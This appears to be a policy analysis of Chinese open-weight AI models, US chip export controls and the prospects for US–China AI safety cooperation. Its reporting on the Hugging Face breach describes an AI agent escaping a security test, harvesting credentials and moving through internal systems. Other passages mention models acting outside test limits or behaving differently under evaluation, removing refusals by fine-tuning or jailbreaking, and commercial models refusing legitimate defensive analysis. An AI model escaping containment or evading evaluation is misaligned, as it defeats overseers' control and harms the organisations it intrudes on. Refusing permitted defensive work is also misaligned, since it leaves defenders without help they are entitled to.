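# Chinese Open-Weight AI Models, Export Controls and US–China Safety Cooperation

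## What open-weight models are and how chip controls became tied to safety

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can download, run and change it. The big American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their best models closed-weight, meaning the parameters stay private and customers can use the models only through a service. Chinese developers have mostly chosen open weights. DeepSeek, the internet group Alibaba and the start-ups Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the weights of strong models, and people all over the world build on them.

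Chinese open-weight models need advanced AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States has limited China's access to these chips, and to the equipment for making them, through a series of export rules called the chip controls. Meanwhile, the two governments have begun to discuss AI safety. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and again in the United States that September. Safety cooperation here means joint or coordinated work by the governments, or by their experts and companies, to reduce accidents, misuse and loss of control.

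### Weights, and what a downloaded copy allows

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. When someone types a question, the program turns the text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The developer sets the weights through training, which involves running enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusting the weights after each wrong guess. Training a large model takes thousands of chips and weeks or months, while running the finished model takes far fewer chips. Whoever publishes the weights gives away the result of this expensive training.

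*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that "open source" traditionally means that the code, data and methods are public as well as the weights. Most "open" AI releases leave some of these out, so an outsider can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. This limit matters less for safety, because the weights are what a person needs to repurpose the model.

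A user with a copy of the model can run it on a private machine or a rented cloud server. Brookings' *Why Washington Fears China's Open Source AI* stresses how cheap this is. The user can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples, or store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. They can then pass the changed version on. All of this can happen without the developer's knowledge. The practical limit is size. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file is 2.8 terabytes and needs a rack of data-centre chips to run. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family has 0.6 billion parameters and will run on a phone.

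Release is also permanent, because a developer can delete the file from its own page but not from other people's disks. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button". A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change the model for every user at once, whereas the publisher of an open one can only release a new version and hope that people switch. Licences also do little to control how people use open-weight models. Meta's licence for its own models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

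### Which safeguards survive release

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping people cause harm. Some are built into the weights during training. For example, the developer rewards the model for refusing to help make a pathogen, which adjusts the weights to make refusal more likely. Other safeguards run on the servers of whoever hosts the model. These include classifiers (separate models that screen users' messages and the model's responses), monitoring logs for signs of misuse, and banning users.

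When a developer publishes a model's weights, its classifiers, monitoring and bans don't apply to copies that people download and run themselves. The developer receives no logs from these copies and has no user accounts to close. A cloud company that hosts the model can add its own filters but doesn't have to, and users who dislike them can switch to another host or run the model on their own hardware.

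The refusals trained into a model stay in the file until somebody removes them. According to Özcan and colleagues, fine-tuning can defeat them at minimal cost and effort, and so can jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model answers what it would otherwise refuse. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often failed to detect the damage. So none of the developer's safeguards can be relied on to stop a determined person after release.

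Refusals can also hinder defenders. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall recounts how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test in the summer of 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish open models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to look at some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Researchers whom Hall interviewed add that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, such as the permissions an agent has and whether it works inside an isolated environment. Careful operators can use that software as a safeguard, but it offers no protection against an operator who means harm and builds it to suit.

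Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so keeping them private does not prevent it. DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 model into smaller ones built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama was uncontroversial. The dispute is about Chinese developers distilling closed American models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) attributes the low training costs of Chinese models partly to distillation and partly to more efficient designs. To the extent that this is right, cheap Chinese models depend partly on computing power that American developers paid for.

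### The chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the rule covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing. BIS tightened it a year later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* lists among the changes new types of controlled chipmaking equipment and a licence requirement for exporting that equipment to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes. Another round of controls followed in December 2024.

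In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a tiered, worldwide licensing system for chips. The rule also included a model control, an export rule on trained models themselves, which covered certain weights but exempted any that a developer had already published. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

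The United States then partly reopened chip sales to China. On December 8, 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's best, to approved customers there. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the arrangement included a 25 percent payment to the United States. In January 2026, BIS moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Chinese government was slow to allow imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s arrived only in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, under import licences that Beijing granted one by one. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, but in November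 its interim chief executive said that it was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The newest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts rented computing power. Chinese companies that cannot import chips can still use them remotely in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 of them. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips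 going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American-headquartered buyers.

It also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for model weights. American policy thus controls chips, and increasingly access to chips, but not model weights.

### Two ties to safety

Morrison Foerster describes the series of chip controls as part of a geopolitical effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power required for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A government could want that for purely military or commercial reasons, without any concern for AI safety.

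Supporters of the controls tied them to safety by arguing that a sufficiently strong model could help its user break into a power grid or design a pathogen, and that withholding chips from a rival would prevent or at least delay its gaining that ability. The Diffusion Rule made this reasoning official. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to those who would accept safety and security conditions. The language of the November 2026 rule is more competitive, referring to undermining the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, nevertheless connects that rule to growing worry about hacking and bioweapon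 design.

The weakness of this argument is the assumption that whoever controls the training of strong models also controls who uses them. If a Chinese developer trains a strong model despite the controls and publishes it, a malicious actor in a third country can use it without a licence or the chips needed to train it. Just Security argued in August 2026 that guarding technological chokepoints belongs to a world that "no longer exists". That conclusion may be too hasty, since even a temporary delay can be worthwhile.

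Critics argue that the chip controls harm safety by making US proposals for cooperation look suspect. If a government withholds chips to stay ahead of China and then proposes that both countries restrain dangerous AI, China may suspect that the proposal is also meant to hold it back. Chinese state media already describe the controls as a way of holding China back, and *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) quotes the phrase "AI Iron Curtain". Xi warned of "new historical injustices" from unequal access to AI when he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

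Propaganda is poor evidence of what Chinese negotiators privately believe, but American statements have done little to dispel the suspicion. In September 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies backed slower development, Trump called warnings of extinction a "hoax", said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and suggested that slowing down would help China.

The controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to publish their models' weights, which now helps them get around the controls. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* points out that Chinese start-ups short of chips struggle to serve millions of users while training their next model. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve those users. USCC's *Two Loops*, released by a commission of the US Congress in March 2026, says the open ecosystem lets Chinese developers work close to the frontier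 despite their shortage of computing power. The shortage can only be part of the reason they publish weights, as doing so also brings prestige and undercuts expensive American rivals.

### The main Chinese releases

DeepSeek R1 set off the wave. After it, Chinese companies that had kept their models closed, Baidu among them, began to publish weights. A short list of the landmarks:

- January 2025: DeepSeek R1
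- April 2025: Qwen3, from Alibaba
- July 2025: Kimi K2, from Moonshot AI, and GLM-4.5, from Z.ai
- December 2025: MiMo-V2-Flash, from the phone maker Xiaomi
- February 2026: Qwen3.5, from Alibaba
- July 2026: Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI
- 2026: GLM-5.3, from Z.ai

Kimi K3 drew the most attention. Within a day of its release on July 16, it replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known frontend coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). But one leaderboard is a narrow test, and the best closed American models remain some months ahead overall.

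The strongest open models have come from China for some time. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked the top open model from each region on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. China passed the United States in December 2024 with DeepSeek V3 and was still ahead in January 2026. A second index, built from standard benchmarks, showed similar results. On both, China's lead in quality was smaller than its lead in usage.

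### How widely people use them

There are two common measures of use, and they count very different things.

The first is downloads. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026 the Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. A year earlier the Chinese total was 97 million, behind the American total. Developers also build on Chinese models, which were the base for 70 percent of the new fine-tuned versions that appeared in February 2026. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of its downloads over the past year lower, at 41 percent, but that figure covers the whole platform, where about half of all downloads are of models from individuals or groups with no clear home country.

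Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. Without them, the Chinese total would be about 210 million, well below the American one. Roughly three-quarters of all downloads are of models with under 10 billion parameters. Software companies' automated tests download the same small files repeatedly, and each download counts, while a firm that downloads DeepSeek R1 once and serves a million customers from its own machines may count only once. A Qwen model with 2 billion parameters had nearly 207 million downloads by May 2026, compared with about 25 million for R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Ranking models by downloads is therefore close to the reverse of ranking them by concern about dangerous capabilities.

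The other measure is how much text models process, counted in tokens. The usual source is OpenRouter, a marketplace that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models. The Chinese share of tokens among the leading open models there rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, open or closed, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites.

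Token counts reflect real use better than downloads do, but OpenRouter records only a small part of that use. Its customers are developers who can switch models easily, and many of them presumably choose the cheapest model that is good enough. Its data leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly, companies that buy from a model's developer, and anyone who runs a private copy. An agent that works through a large codebase overnight will also use more tokens than thousands of short conversations. The rankings can change quickly, too. Xiaomi's model reached 27 percent of open-model tokens within about a month of its release.

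Estimates of the wider market are even rougher. Mozilla says open models from all countries account for roughly a third of real-world AI use and 4 percent of revenue. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, which draws on Mozilla's report, puts their share at 20 percent of tokens.

Still, both measures moved the same way at about the same time, and the change is too large for test scripts to explain. Developers in many countries, including some at well-known American companies, have adopted Chinese open-weight models. Neither measure can show who is using the models for what, or how many copies are running with the refusals removed.

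### The question and three answers

The United States imposed chip controls to keep China behind, but Chinese models are now on servers around the world, and neither government can recall them. Views differ on how this affects the prospects for cooperation on safety. One view is that it makes cooperation easier, because the United States has less left to withhold and both countries face the same risks from models that anyone can download. Another is that the models have themselves become a source of conflict, so disputes about distillation, security and market share will carry over into any safety talks. A third is that export controls still serve safety, because computing power continues to limit what China can train and deploy, and the resulting US lead gives it time to develop safeguards and leverage to negotiate a deal.

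## The case that the spread of models makes safety cooperation easier

People who think that Chinese open-weight models make cooperation easier start from a fact that many in Washington regard as a defeat: nobody can take the models back. If neither government can decide who uses a model, they have one thing fewer to bargain over and one more problem in common. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

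1. Nobody can withhold weights that are already public, so a government gives nothing away by discussing their safety.
2. Criminals and other third parties can turn the same models on either country, so both are exposed.
3. Either country can test the weights on its own machines, without entering the other's laboratories.
4. The two governments can therefore discuss the safety of released models without first settling their dispute over chips.

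Nobody seems to endorse the whole argument. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper come closest in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026). They call open-weight models a "pragmatic starting point" for cooperation because both governments want open models to flourish and researchers anywhere can inspect them. But they don't claim that talks have no downsides, and they expect tension over the chip controls. Other experts and officials support one or two steps of the argument, and some would reject another.

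### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-known case of a Chinese model helping an American company defend itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the attack to a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software to run code on one of its machines. The attacker then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. An AI agent system carried out the whole attack in many thousands of small steps.

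Hugging Face wanted language models to read a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. This required submitting real attack commands, and the commercial models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* quotes the company as naming Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own servers, which kept the stolen credentials in-house, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Days later, OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

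In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that the episode shows the importance of international cooperation when AI systems fail unexpectedly. This reads too much into the episode, because nobody in China had to cooperate. Hugging Face used a model that anyone can download, and could have done so without Z.ai knowing. Xiao also writes that the Chinese model helped to contain the agent, whereas Hugging Face credits it with analysing the log.

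Others drew a competitive lesson. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues on safety grounds that the United States should develop safer open-weight models of its own, because it will otherwise cede the field to China. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a capable model ready on their own machines, but added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

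So the episode supports the fairly modest claim that once a model is public, people in a rival country can use it for their own protection without any government's permission. The example is also awkward because the attacking models were American and at least one was unreleased.

### What is left to withhold

Few people dispute that governments cannot control model weights once they are public. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that he doubts American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, proposes "selective sharing", in which officials start with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time.

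Talks about public models can still give information away, because an official who discusses one also reveals what her government has noticed about it and which of its own systems it worries about. Former American officials count this as a reason to talk. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports their view that safety talks offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials are presumably aware of this view.

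Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment supports talks but would limit them to prevent leaks. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he says that neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger. He also wants American officials to consult the AI companies first, to avoid revealing trade secrets by accident. These precautions seem a good enough answer to the worry about leaks, since two delegations can discuss how easily users remove GLM-5.2's refusals without mentioning anything that either would want to hide.

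The bigger difficulty is that developers and governments can still withhold the next model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. It gave access to organisations that could use Mythos to strengthen their own systems, eventually about 150 in 15 countries. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that none was Chinese and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a request from a Chinese think tank. In June, the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, the version with added safeguards. By mid-July it had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users.

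Chinese developers could also hold models back. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, point out that the Chinese government is not guaranteed to keep supporting open weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* suggested in July 2026 that limits might now be necessary.

There is some evidence that the withheld models, more than the public ones, brought the two governments together. MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official talks. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that in May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's main foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos as an example of why the risks of AI had become a global issue. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most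 Powerful Models* that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the American lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all. Bessent has an interest in saying so, but if he is even partly right, China agreed to talk because the United States still had something to withhold, which is nearly the reverse of the argument's first step.

### Who is exposed

The claim that both countries are exposed has the widest support. Singer writes that people can use a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, makes a similar point about open models that could help someone make a biological weapon, writing that the risks "belong to no individual state but pose risks to all". Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like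 a pathogen, not a missile*, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a handful of states keep in known places under a chain of command. Chinese models now process about two-thirds of the tokens that developers in the "Global South" send through OpenRouter, and the Chinese military cannot order those models to be shut down.

Official statements also support this argument. In May 2026, Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. In September, Xi told Trump that they could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A month later, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to guard against risks and discuss common rules, as Xinhua's *China's top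 diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports.

These Chinese statements are about AI in general, and none singles out open weights as a danger. The chair's statement from the Shanghai AI conference in July, reproduced in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), urges joint action against the abuse of AI by terrorists and organised criminals. It praises open source in a separate paragraph and does not connect the two. But Loke and Casper find Chinese regulators more specific at home, where the Cyberspace Administration of China has urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly.

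Trump's position is less clear. According to the Chinese account, he agreed that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on AI. Hours before the meeting, he had posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his name for AI, "exactly where it is". The White House had published no account of the meeting by the next morning (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

Both countries can be exposed, but to different degrees. In cybersecurity, organisations with access to Mythos could look for holes in their systems before criminals had anything similar, and Chinese organisations could not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, found that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months in cyber ability, which is roughly the head start American defenders have. Some of the benefit still reaches China, because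 when a software company repairs a flaw, every customer can install the update. But those updates don't fix flaws in a Chinese bank's own unusual software.

An engineered pathogen would threaten the United States and China more equally than AI hacking does, since an epidemic crosses borders. The evidence for that danger is thinner, though. Goldsmith writes that AI tools for designing biological agents apparently cannot yet create or modify pathogens that are dangerous at scale, so officials have to take more of the threat on trust. AI hacking is plainly happening, but the two countries are not equally prepared for it. The two risks that experts mention most often therefore each have a weakness as grounds for cooperation.

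It is also unclear how much of the misuse depends on open weights. Semafor reports that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use mostly closed AI models to plan attacks. This suggests that cooperation confined to open-weight models would miss much of terrorists' current use of AI, though it doesn't show that open-weight models are safe.

*A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), by Dylan Welch for the German Marshall Fund, lists incidents in which models acted outside the limits of a safety test. Their developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as China's Moonshot. The 2026 record therefore doesn't support either country's view that the other is the problem, a difficulty summed up in the headline of an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

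But the two countries may not need to be equally exposed to cooperate. A country that expects one serious attack a year still has reason to share warnings with one that expects three. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends "parallel" action, in which each government shares what it knows and takes the precautions it thinks worthwhile, whether or not the other does the same. Neither government would then have to calculate which of them gains more.

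### Testing without a visit

The strongest part of the case is that open weights allow independent testing. A tester in Beijing or Washington can download a model, compute a digital fingerprint of the file to confirm that the other side has the same one, and ask the model any questions she likes. She can then fine-tune it to stop refusing requests and measure how much it would help a determined criminal. She doesn't need the developer's permission for any of this. A tester of a closed model has to use the developer's service, and the developer can refuse her requests or suspend her account. Loke and Casper conclude that open weights require "no blind trust" between the countries.

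Testers on both sides are already doing this. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face had used, was the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at the time. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested DeepSeek's models. In China, a think tank with government ties has tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks.

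Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, monitors models from 15 leading developers in China and the United States. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* covers four risks: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. AI Safety in China reported that Concordia's updated monitor in the summer of 2026 showed risk indices rising severalfold. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes its own broad assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). According to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the laboratory's results similar to his company's. If testers in both countries find the same dangers, their delegations can at least skip arguing about whether those dangers exist.

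Supporters rarely explain why the two countries need to cooperate if each can test the other's public models alone. The answer has to be that comparing notes improves the tests. For example, Sheehan mentions models that may behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated. Having the weights doesn't solve that problem, and two groups of researchers might solve it sooner than one. This benefit is real but smaller than the word "verification" suggests.

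Test results can be sensitive, too. Publishing a score is usually harmless, but publishing the exact prompts that made a model explain how to culture a virus is not. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests that governments classify some evaluations while scientists standardise others for open use. AISI showed that this is possible when it reported how many months the open models were behind without publishing instructions for an attack.

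Political sensitivity is harder to manage. Access to the same model won't settle what counts as a fair test of it. A government that finds a flaw in a rival's model can warn the developer, or it can warn the developer's customers and recommend a domestic product. Loke and Casper admit that the temptation to "weaponize safety standards" will be strong. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai shares that fear from a Chinese perspective. She supports exchanges on test methods and incidents, but warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, and says that China would not accept risk assessments defined by the United States alone.

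### Leaving chips out

Americans who disagree about chip export controls tend to agree that safety talks should not cover them. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter controls to preserve the largest possible lead over China. He thinks tighter controls would not rule out cooperation on safety, but he would keep them out of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander would also leave them out, and Singer rejects any "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

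This consensus is a little too convenient for the American side. Keeping chips off the agenda leaves the American controls in place, so the Americans give up nothing by proposing it. At the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, they brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who, according to Singer, wanted the controls lifted.

Some Chinese experts now separate the issues. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao, of the same Tsinghua centre as Xiao, distinguishes competition over chips, computing power, models and export controls from shared risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. He lists models under competition, but an open-weight model can compete commercially and pose a shared risk at the same time. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before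 a round of talks. This is a mild form of linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on another, and it falls far short of demanding that the controls be lifted. Still, the American rule on rented computing power took effect in November 2026, the month for which the governments had planned their next exchange.

Commercial rivalry would remain even if the diplomats kept to their agenda. Companies find it hard to open themselves even to competitors in their own country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Open weights remove part of this difficulty, because Anthropic doesn't need Moonshot's consent to test Kimi K3. But testing the weights doesn't oblige Moonshot to explain how it trained the model or to delay a profitable release.

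MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to work on making open models more secure, which they call an unsolved technical problem. They would not ask China to delay its releases, and they think pressing it to restrict them would be a mistake, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies by other means. They are probably right about Beijing. But nobody can recall an open model once it is published, so the decision to publish matters most, and the talks they propose would not address it.

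### Released and unreleased models

All four steps of the argument depend on the model being public. The developer of an unreleased model still has something to hide, and outsiders can test the model only if the developer lets them. Chip controls also directly affect who can train the next model. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument as it applies to GLM-5.2 but reject it for the models Z.ai and OpenAI are training now.

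In the attack on Hugging Face, the investigators used a public model, but at least one of the attacking models was still inside OpenAI. If the agent had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Chinese officials would have wanted to know whether the attack was deliberate and whether OpenAI had stopped it. They could not have found out by testing public weights. Xiao is particularly worried about this case, because a government that distrusts its rival may mistake a technical failure for an act of hostility. The designated emergency contacts she suggests would help, but they have little to do with open weights.

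Cooperation on released models also starts late, because by the time both governments can freely examine the weights, neither can prevent the release. They can still warn hospitals and repair software, which is worth doing. But if open models continue to trail closed ones by about half a year in cyber ability, the best guide to what criminals will soon be able to download is a closed model that only its developer and a few approved testers can examine.

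Sharing methods partly avoids this problem, because a laboratory can explain how it tests a model before release, or how it builds a sandbox (the sealed environment in which it runs a risky model), without describing the model itself. Sheehan puts sandboxes high on his list of topics for technical exchanges, and both OpenAI and Moonshot could benefit from such exchanges after the summer's escapes.

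Limits on what either country may train would be harder to agree on. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked at Brookings in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said, citing different perceptions of risk and a lack of data. Loke and Casper hope that a working group on open-weight models could eventually lead to red lines for closed models as well. This is the most speculative part of their case, because each government would have to take the other's word for things it can check itself when the weights are public.

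## The case that open models have become a new object of rivalry

China hawks in Washington agree that nobody can recall a published model, and they see this as a reason to fight harder over which models the world adopts. The fullest statement of their view is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report published on November 20, 2026 by Republican chairmen Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the House select committee on China. They argue that Chinese developers copy abilities from American models, offer the resulting models at prices American companies struggle to match, and leave foreign businesses reliant on suppliers who answer to Beijing.

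Businesses tend to pick the cheapest model that does the job. If that model is Chinese year after year, their software and their engineers' habits will come to suit Chinese models best. The argument holds without a secret backdoor or a very well coordinated plan. On this view, talks about the safety of open-weight models are also talks about a product that one country is exporting and the other wants to keep out.

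### Three American users

The committees' first finding is that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to trace. Their evidence comes from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that an assistant built on Qwen handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, while another model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash said its engineers had downloaded or tried models from at least six Chinese companies. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with computing costs of at least $5,000.

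Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The public found out only because an independent developer identified the base model.

Spending figures also reveal little about how many companies use Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash have never paid a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees chose at least two of their cases after executives had spoken publicly. Airbnb's chief executive had praised Qwen as "fast and cheap", as The Wire China (2025) reported, and the committees' letter to DoorDash cited a post by one of its founders. Three cases can't show how common the practice is, but they support the claim that it is hard to trace, because the committees would probably not have identified a company that kept quiet.

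Airbnb disputes the emphasis, telling Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The committees also concede that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. This concession matters because data security was one of the two concerns in the passages that House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quotes from the first letter to Airbnb.

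The second finding, that price, easy customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, is hardly controversial. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Critics of the investigation also accept the finding but draw the opposite conclusion from it. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say that discouraging use of the Chinese models would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They are probably right as long as no American model is as cheap and as good.

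### The distillation dispute

The third and most hostile finding is that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. OpenAI had already made this accusation in February 2026, when it told the House China committee that DeepSeek was using distillation to free-ride on American laboratories, as Asia Times reports. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of the same thing. On April 23, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly Chinese actors. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate Trump's visit to Beijing the following month. The Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

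On July 21, five days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Bessent said on television that officials were "finding watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, as MeriTalk reports. The next day, according to the German broadcaster DW (2026), Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through an internal system that switched between access routes to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had bought servers with advanced Nvidia chips and had probably trained on them remotely in Thailand.

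Bessent then wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale, as quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled goods or technology. Moonshot could lose access to American chips, software and cloud services if it were listed.

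Moonshot replied that its gains came from original improvements to the model's architecture. According to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all. The ministry weakened this denial by also arguing that companies in both countries distil routinely.

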